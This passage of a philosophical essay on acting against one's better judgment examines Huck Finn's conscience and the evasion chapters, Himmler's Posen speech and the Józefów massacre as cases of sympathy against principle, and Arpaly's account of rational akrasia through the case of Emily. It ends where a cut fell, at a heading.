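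The boys dig a tunnel. Tom considers sawing off Jim's leg but decides there isn't enough need. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's bread, which nearly breaks his teeth, and Huck reports that nothing could have worked better. They fill the hut with spiders, snakes and rats, although Jim has told them he doesn't want any. He writes a journal in the blood from rat bites and can't sleep because some of the animals are always awake. One night the boys steal a grindstone for him to carve inscriptions on, but it is too heavy for them, so they fetch Jim. He slips off his chain, climbs out through the tunnel and rolls the stone back to the hut, where the boys help him put the chain back on.

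Tom enjoys all this so much that he talks of keeping it up for eighty years and leaving Jim for their children to free. Finally he sends anonymous letters warning the family of a raid, and fifteen farmers turn up with guns. The three escape under fire, but Tom is shot in the calf. Jim refuses to leave until a doctor has treated Tom, and is recaptured as a result. Some of his captors want to hang him, but they settle for hitting him, chaining his hands and both legs, and feeding him bread and water. When Tom hears about this in his sickbed, he announces that Jim has been free all along. He gives Jim forty dollars for being such a patient prisoner, the same sum the swindlers got for betraying Jim.

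### Whom Huck feels sorry for

Bennett thought people could correct bad principles by checking them against their sympathies. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Huck's sympathies aren't a reliable check, because the principles he grew up with have already shaped them.

Some of Clarke's evidence comes from the raft scenes. People who feel sorry for someone usually feel sorry for his family too, since they know the family must also be suffering. Huck feels no sympathy for Jim's wife and children, though Clarke thinks he probably would have if they had been white. Because Huck regards them as property, he sympathises with their owner instead, and his sympathy strengthens the bad morality that Bennett wanted it to correct.

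Other scenes near the farm fit this argument. The day after he tears up the letter, Huck invents a steamboat explosion to explain his late arrival to Mrs Phelps. She asks whether it hurt anybody, and he says no, it killed a black man. She says that was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. Huck is playing a part and may only be saying what she would expect, but the line comes to him easily. Soon afterwards he sees a mob carrying the two swindlers, tarred and feathered, out of town on a rail. These men sold Jim, yet Huck feels sick and sorry for them and thinks that people can be "awful cruel to one another". He never connects this thought with what he and Tom go on to do in the hut.

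Huck does sometimes sympathize with slaves. Clarke notes that Huck strongly disapproves of selling members of a slave family to different buyers. Many white Missourians also had misgivings about selling slaves down the river, where the work was harsher. Clarke uses these attitudes to explain why Huck can keep Jim's secret from chapter 8 to chapter 16 with an untroubled conscience. When they first meet on the run, Jim has just escaped being sold to New Orleans, away from his family, and even a supporter of slavery could regret such a sale. By chapter 16 Jim is talking about freedom instead, and Huck's conscience starts to trouble him.

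If Clarke is right about this, Huck found it easy to feel for Jim as long as the morality of his society allowed it. But that doesn't explain why he went on protecting Jim after his conscience opposed it. Clarke accepts that sympathy helped Huck resist his conscience then, and denies only that people can count on it to do so.

### White inside

Huck never doubts that slavery is right, even while he risks his life to free a slave. Clarke explains this with a remark Huck makes after the escape. When Jim says he won't move without a doctor, Huck tells the reader, "I knowed he was white inside".

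Huck has already noticed that Jim doesn't behave as Huck was brought up to expect. Earlier on the river, he heard Jim moaning at night for his wife and children, and concluded that Jim cared as much for his family as white people do for theirs, although it "don't seem natural". According to Clarke, Huck treats Jim as an exception instead of questioning what he was taught about black people in general. Clarke compares this to apartheid South Africa, which treated some foreigners as "honorary whites", and to Pino, a racist in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, who admires several black celebrities and decides that they are "more than black".

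Making an exception also relieves Huck's discomfort. The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. They can reduce it by changing either the behaviour or the beliefs. Clarke suggests that Tom's game temporarily relieves Huck's dissonance, because he can act as if he is freeing Jim while helping to delay the escape. Deciding that Jim is white inside works better, because Huck can then justify freeing him without rethinking slavery.

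This explains well why Huck shows no particular concern for the dozen or so other slaves he meets after chapter 16. It is less convincing about the three weeks in the hut. Clarke says the idea that Jim is white inside comes to Huck only at the end of the evasion, so it couldn't have restrained him earlier. But Huck says he *knew* it, and that he expected Jim to answer as he did, which sounds like an opinion he already held. If so, he went along with the rats and the candlestick while thinking Jim was as good as a white man, and his habit of deferring to Tom may explain his behavior better than his view of Jim's status does.

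### One lie and several possible beliefs

Clarke also has a rival explanation of Huck's lie to the slave hunters. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realising it. Clarke proposes that Huck has unconsciously concluded something much weaker, that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get. The slave hunters would probably have delivered Jim to a new owner, who would have worked him hard down the river, far from his family. Huck could want to prevent that and still have no objection to Jim being a slave closer to home. This fits quite well with Chapter 31, where Huck's first idea for helping Jim is to get him back to Miss Watson.

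Either belief would explain the lie, and Clarke sees no obvious reason in the first sixteen chapters to prefer Arpaly's. The difficulty applies well beyond Huck. Nobody can observe an unconscious belief, so we have to infer it as the best explanation of what a person does, which requires ruling out other beliefs that would have led to the same act. Some of these may differ only in how far a perception has developed, or in what direction. Clarke thinks we often know too little about the unconscious mind to rule them out. He doesn't deny that people can deserve praise for inverse akrasia, but he thinks philosophers should be more cautious about saying that a particular person does.

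The lesson of Huck's reluctance depends on which of these beliefs he holds. If he recognises that Jim is a person like himself, he has a reason to reject slavery. If he has decided that Jim is white inside, he has a reason to free Jim but leave everyone else enslaved. If he thinks only that Jim deserves somewhat better, he has a reason to send him home to Miss Watson. Any of the three beliefs could have led him to tell the men in the skiff that Jim was white.

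On Clarke's reading of Arpaly, Huck would deserve praise only if he acted from the belief that Jim is human, because Jim's humanity is what makes it right to protect him. That seems too strict. Betraying Jim would also be wrong because of what he would suffer, and if Huck wants to spare him the plantation and the loss of his family, he is responding to that reason. He would then deserve less credit than Arpaly gives him, but more than Kant's shopkeeper. Helping Jim because he is "really" white inside is a much worse reason, like Ron's sparing Tamara because she is Jewish.

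A person's behavior on other occasions can narrow the possible explanations for what they did. Clarke argues that if Huck had learned that full moral status depends on being human and not on being white, he would treat other black people better after chapter 16, and there is no sign that he does. This is good evidence that Huck hasn't reached a general principle, but weaker evidence that he never saw Jim as a person, because people often fail to generalize from what they know about a friend.

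### The question Huck never asks

Clarke traces Huck's later failures to his decision, after the slave hunters left, to do whatever came handiest. He concludes from the novel that people need to deliberate consciously about morality, especially to discover that assumptions they grew up with are wrong. He admits that thinking harder might not have led Huck to reject slavery, or even to see that he and Tom were torturing Jim, but argues that it would have given him a chance to do so.

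Bennett's Huck can't conceive of any other morality, so he could hardly have used that chance. Clarke replies that Huck knows about abolitionists and expects people to call him one for keeping Jim's secret. Huck also knows that some states don't allow slavery, and he has heard his father rage about a black man from Ohio who could vote there. Abolitionists worked in towns on the Illinois side of the river, a short boat trip from Huck's home, so he could have found out why they opposed slavery. He could also have checked whether other black people fitted what he had learned about them. Clarke condemns Huck only for never asking whether slavery is wrong, not for failing to see that it is.

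Twain's memories of his boyhood make this seem a little harsh. In a passage of his autobiography that Holton quotes, Twain says that as a schoolboy he had no aversion to slavery, that he never heard anyone criticise it, and that the local preachers taught that God approved of it. He grew up in Hannibal, the model for Huck's town, just across the river from Illinois. A boy there could evidently live close to abolitionists without hearing their arguments.

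At the farm, Huck comes close to questioning whether helping a slave escape is really so wicked. He can't understand why Tom, who is bright, kind and well brought up, would be willing to do it. He starts to tell Tom to keep out of it, but Tom cuts him off and Huck lets the matter drop. When he later learns that Jim was already free, he is no longer puzzled, because Tom never meant to steal a slave. He doesn't condemn Tom for hiding the truth while Jim was kept in chains.

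Still, Huck thinks hard in chapter 31, and his thinking leads him to write the letter, so his trouble isn't simply that he gives up deliberating. Clarke's advice would have helped only if Huck had examined his belief that Jim was property, and more of the same thinking would not have led him to question it.

### Whether it is the same Huck

Arpaly and Markovits can set all this aside, since they need only a possible Huck, not Twain's. Joshi, who wrote about Huck in 2017, likewise says in a note that he isn't trying to portray Twain's character accurately. An invented Huck who never goes to the farm is enough to show that someone could deserve praise for doing right against his own judgment.

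Huck can't show that sympathy is a good guide, because he is fictional. An author can invent a boy with sound sympathies or rotten ones, and neither is evidence of what to expect from real people. Clarke says that Bennett could probably find another story in which sympathy wins, but that a character whose sympathies a bad morality had never influenced would be less true to life than Huck. Twain's recollections support Clarke. Holton quotes Twain as saying that he and the black children his age were "comrades, and yet not comrades", because of a line that both sides were conscious of.

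Another reply, which Clarke offers on Arpaly's behalf, is that Huck recognised Jim's humanity on the raft and lost sight of it later. This is quite plausible, because on the raft he had Jim for company and nobody to impress, whereas at the farm he has Tom, whom he admires more than anyone. Huck's later conduct can't take away the credit he earned earlier, if he earned any. But if his perception of Jim's humanity faded when Tom turned up, it was not very dependable, even if it was accurate while it lasted. Huck's concern for Jim also seems deeper in some respects than in others. He keeps trying to free Jim despite the threat of hell and fifteen armed farmers, but Tom's enthusiasm is enough to make him ignore Jim's pain.

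Readers disagree about how far the evasion changes Huck. An essay in VQR, an American literary magazine, describes him as powerless to stop Tom but still true to his friendship with Jim. Huck does object to many of Tom's ideas, and when the farmers put Jim in heavy chains, he hopes they will take one or two off. But he also had a workable plan of his own and helped put Jim's chain back on, so "powerless" is too generous. Another VQR essay calls his heroism "unsustained" and treats even his decision to go to hell as partly a defeat, because he still believes that slavery is right. Holton says that Clarke and the philosopher Kristina Gehrman regard Huck as deeply flawed, largely because of the evasion.

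Holton mostly sets these chapters aside, following Ernest Hemingway's advice to stop reading before them. He says he doesn't know what to make of them, and that Twain seems to have stopped portraying Huck's psychology with care. Many critics read the chapters as an allegory of the period after the Civil War, when Southern states used new laws to keep freed slaves unequal and exploitable. In this reading, Tom, who keeps a free man prisoner, stands for the people in charge, and Huck for the well-meaning whites who went along with them. Clarke accepts this reading, but it weakens his case somewhat. If Twain made Huck go along with Tom for the sake of the allegory, Huck's actions at the farm are weaker evidence of what he felt on the river.

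Even so, Clarke's case against relying on sympathy doesn't depend entirely on the ending. Huck sides with the owner of Jim's children in chapter 16, a few pages before he saves Jim, and readers who skip the ending, as Hemingway advised, will still read that scene.

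## Himmler, Goebbels and the policemen who asked not to shoot

On the raft, Huck acts on his sympathy and against his conscience. Bennett's essay contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS, the Nazi force that ran the concentration camps, and oversaw the murder of Europe's Jews. Germans killed six million Jews, according to the historian Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). Bennett argues that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but overcame it because he sincerely believed that he ought to kill them.

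### Pity as a burden

On 4 October 1943, Himmler gave a three-hour speech to SS generals in Posen, now Poznań in Poland. He spoke openly of exterminating the Jewish people, in a passage that the Jewish Virtual Library reprints in *The “Final Solution”*. He reminded the generals what it was like to see 100 corpses side by side, or 500, or 1,000. He told them that going through this and staying decent, apart from cases of "human weakness", had made them hard. He called it a page of glory in their history that nobody would ever write.

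Himmler also complained about the sympathies of ordinary Germans. He said they all supported getting rid of the Jews, but each of the 80 million then wanted an exception for "his one decent Jew", whom he considered first-rate and unlike the others. Huck makes a similar exception when he decides that Jim is white inside. Such exceptions don't challenge the principle, but Himmler saw that 80 million of them would make it harder to act on.

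Bennett thinks Himmler wanted his men to keep their sympathies and act against them. Himmler once boasted that the SS had wiped out the Jews without damage to its men's minds and souls. He said they had risked either becoming "heartless ruffians" who no longer treasured life, or going soft and having nervous breakdowns. When his physician, Felix Kersten, protested at the suffering the killing would cause, Himmler reportedly replied that greatness had to step over dead bodies, and that it would be a great burden for him. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a lifelong division in his mind. Bennett accepts this diagnosis and concludes that Himmler's bad morality overrode his sympathy.

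Bennett is surely right that Himmler had principles. Elsewhere in his speech at Posen, Himmler imagines a subordinate objecting that it is inhuman to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch, because the work would kill them. Himmler replies that this man is a murderer of his own blood, since German soldiers would die if nobody dug the ditch. He responds to an appeal to sympathy with a competing obligation, as people with principles often do.

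It is less clear that he pitied the Jews. Bennett takes staying decent to mean keeping one's human sympathies, but earlier in the speech Himmler said that an SS man must be decent to "members of our own blood and to nobody else". A man could be decent in that sense without feeling anything for the people he shot. The historian Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* (2023), finds no sympathy in the speech for the murdered, but a good deal for the SS men who had carried out such a difficult task. The remark about ruffians who no longer treasure life fits Bennett's reading better, though even there Himmler's concern was for his men's characters. His stomach trouble may show that something was bothering him, but it doesn't show that he pitied the Jews.

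In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her report on the trial of the SS officer who organised the deportations, the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt (1963) suggested how a man could feel pity and still talk only about himself. She wrote that most of the killers were not sadists, and that their superiors tried to weed out men who enjoyed the work. The superiors therefore had to overcome the "animal pity" that normal people feel when they see physical suffering, and that Himmler himself apparently felt quite strongly. According to Arendt, Himmler did this by getting the killers to direct their pity towards themselves. Instead of thinking about the horrible things they did to people, they could think about the horrible things they had to watch and how heavily the task weighed on them.

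If Arendt is right, the killers did not need to become numb. A man who feels sorry for himself at a mass grave may be as upset as one who feels sorry for the victims, but his distress gives him no reason to spare anyone. He may even take it as proof of how much he is sacrificing for his country. Bennett hoped that people would check their principles against their sympathies, but this can work only while their sympathy is still for the other person.

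Arendt also thought that evil in Nazi Germany had lost the quality of temptation, by which most people recognise it. Many Germans, she wrote, must have been tempted not to murder and not to let their neighbours go to their deaths, but they had learned how to resist temptation. In such a society, weakness of will would usually take the form of inverse akrasia, and the people Himmler described as cases of human weakness would include some of those who behaved best.

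### A theologian without the conflict

The third conscience in Bennett's essay belongs to Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian who seems to have avoided the conflict altogether. Edwards taught that everyone deserves hell and that God arbitrarily spares some people, a morality Bennett considers worse than Himmler's. Edwards thought God wanted damnation because it was right, not that it was right merely because God wanted it. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that since God is infinitely excellent, any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite pain.

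Edwards apparently found nothing painful in the thought of damnation. He wrote that the saints in heaven will feel no pity when they hear the shrieks of the damned, because they will know that God feels none, and that the sight will make them enjoy their own happiness more. Bennett points out that this assumes people can adjust their pity to suit an authority, and he suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life.

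That is a guess about Edwards's feelings based on his theology, and Bennett admits it may be unfair. A preacher who frightens people with hell may be trying to save them from it. The saints are a clearer case than Edwards because their feelings, unlike Himmler's, agree completely with their judgment. If that judgment is wrong, they feel nothing that might lead them to doubt it.

### Goebbels on a tired evening

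Himmler, as Bennett describes him, never gave in to his pity. Arpaly imagines Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, giving in to his. She says Goebbels's diaries and some of his speeches show that he had surprisingly frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness of will and blamed on fatigue and stress. He overcame them fairly easily, much as a polite person resists the urge to be rude at a family dinner.

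Arpaly imagines that Goebbels, tired at the end of a long day, for once can't resist letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. He acts against his better judgment and at little risk to himself. She stipulates that he acts for the same reasons as Huck, so on her account he deserves some praise, but she thinks the amount is negligible because he lacks depth of concern.

She is referring to how strongly a person cares about something, and she illustrates it with three people who help others. One cares so much that she keeps helping even when severe depression makes it hard to pay attention to anyone else. Another helps as long as she has no serious troubles of her own. The last is in bed on a Sunday morning when a charity calls, thinks "Oh, why not?" and donates because her credit card is within reach. All three act for moral reasons, but Arpaly thinks the first deserves the most praise and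 the last very little.

A deep concern need not feel intense at any given moment. Arpaly cares more about her friends' well-being than about soda, even though she feels the desire for soda much more strongly when she is thirsty. A person also need not approve of what she cares about. A woman may care deeply about a man and think that she shouldn't, or not realise that she cares at all. Arpaly offers three fairly reliable signs of a deep concern: the emotions a person tends to have, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her from acting on it.

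Goebbels usually suppresses his compassion without much effort and acts on it only when he is worn out. Huck doesn't need to be tired or drunk to help Jim. Arpaly concludes that Huck's concern for Jim is deep and his racism shallow, and that the reverse is true of Goebbels.

Arpaly considers the possibility that Huck simply has poor self-control, and replies that his concern may be strong enough to overwhelm normal self-control. She compares him to Aristotle's brave man, who defends his city because he fears disgrace more than death. The scene with the slave hunters fits both explanations, because either poor self-control or a strong attachment would keep Huck from getting the words out. The torn letter is better evidence for Arpaly's explanation, because Huck had plenty of time to control himself.

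### Deep by whose standard?

Someone who knew nothing about right and wrong could still learn a lot about how deeply people care by watching what they give up, what distracts them and what makes them stop. A convinced Nazi could study Huck and Goebbels this way and agree with Arpaly about how deeply each of them cared. But he would think Goebbels was a good man who had lapsed when he was tired, and Huck was thoroughly bad. Arpaly partly acknowledges this when she says that Goebbels's friends might cite his fatigue to excuse him from blame, while for us it excuses him from praise.

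Himmler's devotion to his cause would also count as deep by these signs. If Bennett is right, Himmler kept to it for years even though it made him ill. Arpaly doesn't have to give him credit for that, because she defines moral concern as concern for what is in fact morally relevant, not for whatever a person takes morality to be. So nobody can judge the depth of someone's *moral* concern without already having a view about what matters morally. She acknowledges this at the end of her paper, where she grants that a full account of moral worth has to wait until we know what makes actions right.

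A theory of praise can reasonably leave that open. But then we can't use depth to decide which of two conflicting attitudes to trust, which is a problem for anyone who wants an extrapolation to weight feelings by their depth.

Depth is also hard to measure from one conflict. When a person's racism overrides his compassion, that shows only that the racism was stronger on that occasion. The compassion might be weak, or it might be strong and the racism stronger still. To tell which, we would have to see what else the compassion could overcome, such as a threat to his career or the contempt of his friends. Arpaly's signs may also conflict. If Himmler's stomach convulsions came from pity, his pity strongly affected his body but hardly affected what he did, and few people would think better of him for being ill.

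### The offer at Józefów

Goebbels's act of mercy is invented, and Himmler's pity is uncertain. There is better evidence about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, whose compassion may have conflicted with a murderous duty. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) describes them as dock workers, truck drivers, salesmen and clerks, with an average age of 39. The army thought such men too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. Between 1942 and 1944 they killed around 40,000 Jews, according to the philosopher Nick Zangwill in *Perpetrator Motivation*.

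They began on 13 July 1942 in the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Their orders were to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. At daybreak their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them this with tears in his eyes. He said that he didn't like the orders either, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task could step out.

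One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too. They handed in their rifles and waited for other duties.

More men withdrew during the day. One told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and could not shoot. Several asked their sergeant for other work and got guard duty, though a captain refused the same request. Some hung about near the trucks, trying to look busy. Others began shooting and then stopped. One man broke down after he had killed an old woman, and another fired past his fourth victim, ran into the forest and vomited. Most kept shooting until evening, by which time they had killed about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book about the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of its members, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

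Trapp spent the day in the village, away from the shooting. Witnesses saw him weeping like a child and complaining bitterly, but he insisted that orders were orders. He is perhaps the clearest example here of strong feeling without much depth of concern. He had the authority and the compassion to excuse individual men, but he still had the Jews of Józefów shot.

### What the men said about themselves

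Nearly all of this comes from interrogations in the 1960s and early 1970s, when German investigators questioned 210 former members of the battalion. The men were remembering events from twenty or thirty years before, and they had good reason to make themselves look better. Most of those who had shot denied having had a choice. When investigators confronted them with other men's accounts of Trapp's offer, they said they hadn't heard that part of his speech or couldn't remember it. A few were blunter, including one who said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward and another who said he had been cowardly.

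So one man called himself weak for being unable to shoot, while another who did shoot called himself a coward. The first sounds much like Huck, who thinks he "warn't man enough" to turn Jim in. A policeman who had stayed out of the shooting said his officers regarded him as "no man" and left him out of later firing squads. But a man who refuses to shoot is a case of inverse akrasia only if he believes he ought to shoot, and calling himself weak is poor evidence that he does. Trapp had offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to the task, so a man who wanted to get out would naturally say he wasn't up to it, whatever he thought of the orders. Pleading weakness also spared him from telling his comrades that they were committing murder.

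One of the clearest refusals came from a reserve lieutenant who seems to have acted on his judgment, so it doesn't look like akrasia. The evening before the massacre, he said that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and asked for a different assignment. He later told Trapp that he would join no more actions against Jews without an explicit order, and he did not hide his aversion to what the battalion was doing.

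When investigators asked him about his refusal years later, he said that he hadn't needed promotion because he had a prosperous family business, and that he had known many Jews through it. Another man who had refused said similarly that he had a trade to go back to. Having other work explains why they could refuse without worrying about their careers, but not why they wanted to. Knowing Jews might explain that, much as knowing Jim explains why Huck doesn't turn him in.

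### Horror at the killing

The men who began shooting and then stopped are better candidates for inverse akrasia, because they had meant to obey but found they couldn't go on. According to LitCharts' guide to *Ordinary Men*, they mostly spoke of physical revulsion, though Browning allows that an ethical objection may have lain beneath it.

Later events suggest that, for most of the battalion, the horror lay in doing the killing themselves. In *Reflections on a Massacre*, a chapter of the same book, Browning writes that the men who shot to the end were as demoralised as those who had stopped, and that both groups were reacting above all to the horror of the killing itself. The solution was to divide the labour. From then on the policemen mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, while auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of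 the worst work on the spot.

This was enough to keep the battalion going. At Łomazy in August, the auxiliaries did most of the shooting of 1,700 Jews, and a sergeant recalled that his men were "overjoyed" not to have to do it. Years later, many of the policemen described the deportations with detachment and said they had only been in the cordon. Their relief suggests that their distress had not been for the victims, who died anyway. Huck's reluctance is different, since he can't betray Jim even indirectly, by letter.

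The horror also wore off. Browning says that the men who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings much easier. And when a particular victim did move someone, it was not always for a good reason. One policeman asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a mother from Kassel, in Germany, who was there with her daughter. He may have been responding to her being a mother, but Browning says he was dismayed that she was a German Jew. If so, his sympathy depended on nationality, as Huck's depends on race when he sides with the owner of Jim's children.

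The revulsion was at least an obstacle to murder, and a man who vomits after shooting people may be responding partly to what he has done to them. But the revulsion is weak evidence that the men had recognised their victims as people like themselves and were acting on that recognition.

### Whether the killers thought they were right

Whether anyone at Józefów was akratic also depends on what the men believed, and historians disagree about that. Goldhagen argues that they killed because they were antisemites who thought the Jews ought to die. If he is right, the men who shot acted on their better judgment, and a man who believed the same but couldn't continue showed inverse akrasia. Browning thinks that most of the men had a milder antisemitism and that they killed largely out of conformity and deference to authority. On his account, some who shot may have judged that they shouldn't, which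 would make them ordinary akratics who did wrong to avoid looking weak. Others may have reached no verdict. One man told the investigators that he hadn't thought about it at the time and only began to think it was wrong years later.

Goldhagen and Browning interpret Trapp's offer differently. According to Zangwill, Goldhagen finds it hard to believe that the men would have obeyed such a weak order, with no penalty for refusing, unless they approved of it. Browning can reply that publicly deserting one's comrades by stepping forward was penalty enough. Goldhagen also cites survivors who said that the killers were cruel and seemed to enjoy it, which is hard to explain by peer pressure alone. Zangwill takes a position between the two. He thinks that the desire to get rid of the Jews was necessary to explain the killings, but that the men needed other motives too.

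The men's distress doesn't show whether they thought the killing was wrong. They drank heavily after Józefów and avoided talking about it, and one woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the ceiling. Someone who thought the killing was a hard duty, as Himmler told his generals it was, might have behaved the same way. The men hardly mentioned antisemitism under interrogation, but that doesn't settle the question either. Browning concedes that they may have kept quiet because it hadn't motivated them or because it had mattered too much.

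### Without an offer

The men who withdrew at Józefów were right not to shoot, but they didn't save anyone, because others shot in their place. They also suffered fairly little for refusing. Some got unpleasant duties or missed promotion, but their superiors mostly left them alone, and the lieutenant who had objected beforehand went home to Hamburg and was promoted.

By Arpaly's test, the massacre suggests that most of the men's compassion did not go very deep. Many of them were horrified, but the fear of looking weak was enough to keep them shooting. At Łomazy, where nobody offered them a way out, only two men later testified that they had deliberately avoided shooting. There may have been others, but some of the reluctance at Józefów seems to have depended on the commander's permission.

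One of the two, whom Browning calls Paul Metzger, had taken part in two rounds of shooting at Józefów before slipping away among the trucks. At Łomazy he was guarding the edge of the forest when a Jewish man broke away and ran towards him, and he let the man pass. His lieutenant, who was drunk, demanded to know which sentry had done it, but Metzger and his comrades kept quiet. Stopping the man would probably have meant shooting him, so Metzger may only have been reluctant to kill someone at close range again. But this time he had no permission not to shoot, and he took some risk in letting the man go.

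## Emily, who should perhaps leave her chemistry degree

Most readers are glad that Huck lies to the slave hunters, which makes it hard to judge separately whether he was rational. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks his case is a good illustration of how a person can act against her best judgment without acting irrationally. A sceptic could answer that we are just reluctant to criticise a boy who has saved his friend. Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) provides a better test, the case of a graduate student whose decision matters mainly to herself.

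### Emily and Sam

Emily is doing a doctorate in chemistry and believes that, all things considered, she should finish it. But she is dissatisfied and finds it hard to make herself work. According to *It just dawned on me that* (2019), an essay on Arpaly's paper, her dissatisfaction has good causes. For example, her talents may lie elsewhere, and the programme may not fit her research interests. She leaves these things out when she deliberates about whether to continue. One day her feelings overwhelm her and she quits on impulse, still thinking that she ought to stay. A few years later, settled in another job, she realises why she was so unhappy and can explain why she left.

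Arpaly thinks Emily acted more rationally by quitting than she would have by staying. Arpaly's other character, Sam, concludes that he should become a hermit. Suppose Sam is sociable, gets gloomy alone, has plans that depend on other people, and gave all this too little weight in reaching his conclusion. If he left for the woods, his friends would hardly praise him for sticking to that conclusion. He would act more in line with his own beliefs and desires by never getting round to going.

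Sam's case shows only that following a judgment can be a mistake. He might stay at home out of laziness, like the man who missed the collapse of the changing room roof. Emily's case has to show more, that someone can act against her judgment *for* good reasons. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How rational an act is depends on everything the agent believes and wants, including what she leaves out when she deliberates.
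2. Her judgment about what is best is one belief among many, and the others may count heavily against it.
3. So an act that goes against her judgment can fit her beliefs and desires better than the act it recommends.
4. A person can act for good reasons that she hasn't deliberated about and couldn't state at the time.
5. Emily's reasons for leaving cause her dissatisfaction, which makes her leave, so she leaves for those reasons.
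6. Emily is therefore more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying.

A blog post, *Rational Akrasia* (2009), defends the first steps by pointing out that people can be wrong about what their own beliefs and desires support. One commenter objected that if you think option A has a 90 percent chance of winning, choosing A is rational even if you turn out to be wrong. The reply was that the commenter's case involves a mistake about the world, whereas Arpaly is concerned with people who misread the evidence they already have. The post's example is a new mother who, in a bout of depression, judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it. She can't bring herself to do it because she is very attached to the baby, as all her friends can see. It would be very odd to tell her that abandoning the baby would have been more rational.

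Steps 4 and 5 are harder to defend. If Emily couldn't have said why she was quitting, it may be a coincidence that she had good reasons to quit. Arpaly replies that people often act rationally without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about most of her shots, yet we call some of them brilliant. People also change their minds after long exposure to new evidence without deliberately thinking about it, which Arpaly calls "dawning". In another version of the story, it dawns on Emily at the end of her third year that she should leave, and she leaves.

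These examples show that good reasons can move people who haven't deliberated. But neither the tennis player nor the Emily who has changed her mind is going against a judgment. A closer parallel would be a player who has decided to stay at the back of the court, but finds herself running to the net and wins the point. We might well admire the shot, even if she thinks it was undisciplined. If she reliably runs to the net when it is the right place to be, her doing so isn't an accident, just as a cyclist's countersteering isn't.

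Step 5 also requires Emily's unhappiness to be a response to her good reasons for leaving. If a long winter had made her miserable, she would have had the same good reasons to leave, but she wouldn't have left because of them. Her explanation years later is weak evidence of this connection, since someone who has settled into a new career has a strong motive to find good reasons for leaving the old one. Arpaly can stipulate that the explanation is correct, which is enough to show that such a case is possible.

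### An account and a manual

Arpaly doesn't advise anyone to act against their best judgment. She distinguishes an account of when people act rationally from an instruction manual for acting rationally. Many moral philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an act right from the procedure people should use to decide what to do.

A manual couldn't contain the rule "Go against your better judgment", because nobody could follow it. If Emily accepted that she ought to ignore her judgment and quit, she would now judge that she ought to quit, and she would be following her judgment by quitting. The blog post compares the rule to "Don't think of an elephant". But the sentence "Emily would be more rational to leave, though she judges that she should stay" could still be true, and someone else could believe it.

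Arpaly denies that a person's best assessment of what to do, however careful, settles what is rational for her. Trying hard to be rational doesn't guarantee success, and some people who overanalyse their lives would do better with less effort. Much of the resistance to Arpaly comes from reading her account as a guide to making decisions. Someone deciding what to do has to rely on her own best assessment, so it's natural to conclude that this assessment, if she makes it as carefully as she can, settles what is rational for her.

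### Feelings that keep track of reasons

Alison McIntyre defended akrasia in this way before Arpaly did, arguing in 1990 that an akratic act can be one the agent has an internal reason to do. Very roughly, a person has an internal reason, in Bernard Williams's sense, to do something if she could come to be motivated to do it by reasoning from the desires, values and commitments she already has. She may not know she has such a reason, perhaps because of a false belief. If Emily wants to do work she is good at, she has an internal reason to leave chemistry, whether or not she has noticed it.

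Robert Audi's example, also from 1990, is closer to Huck's, though much less is at stake. Brunero (2013) recounts it in *Rational Akrasia*, a paper that shares its title with the blog post. John believes in retribution and thinks he ought to keep his daughter in on Saturday night because she talked on the phone when she should have been studying. When he is about to tell her, he sees in her eyes how upset she will be and lets her off with a stern rebuke. He still thinks he ought to have punished her, but he also wants not to hurt her or provoke her to rebel, and he believes the punishment would do both. Audi holds that the belief in punishing her fits badly with the rest of John's character and ideals, so letting her go out is the rational thing to do on balance.

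Through sympathy, John seems to have noticed something his principle left out. In *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency* (2003), Karen Jones agreed that emotions can alert people to real reasons even when they justifiably judge that there are none. But she thought this was not enough to show that akrasia can be rational, because tracking reasons differs from responding to them. A feeling tracks reasons if it tends to come when they are present and go when they are absent. Responding to reasons also involves a commitment to be guided by them and, above all, a capacity to monitor oneself.

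Emily's dissatisfaction tracks her reasons if it would have lifted in a laboratory that suited her. To be responsive to those reasons as well, she must tend to notice when her moods mislead her and stop relying on them. If she would have quit just as readily because of a bad winter, her feeling may still have been accurate this time, but she had no control over whether to rely on it. Jones thinks people with such control can keep it while acting against their judgment. If their self-monitoring were working properly, they might distrust the judgment and trust the feeling, and the akratic act would then express their commitment to reason better than the judgment does.

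This improves on Arpaly's argument because it explains why Emily deserves some credit for the accuracy of her feeling. It also makes rational akrasia rarer. In Arpaly's story, Emily quits on an impulse when her feelings become too much for her, and we aren't told that she would have resisted a misleading feeling.

### The objection from coherence

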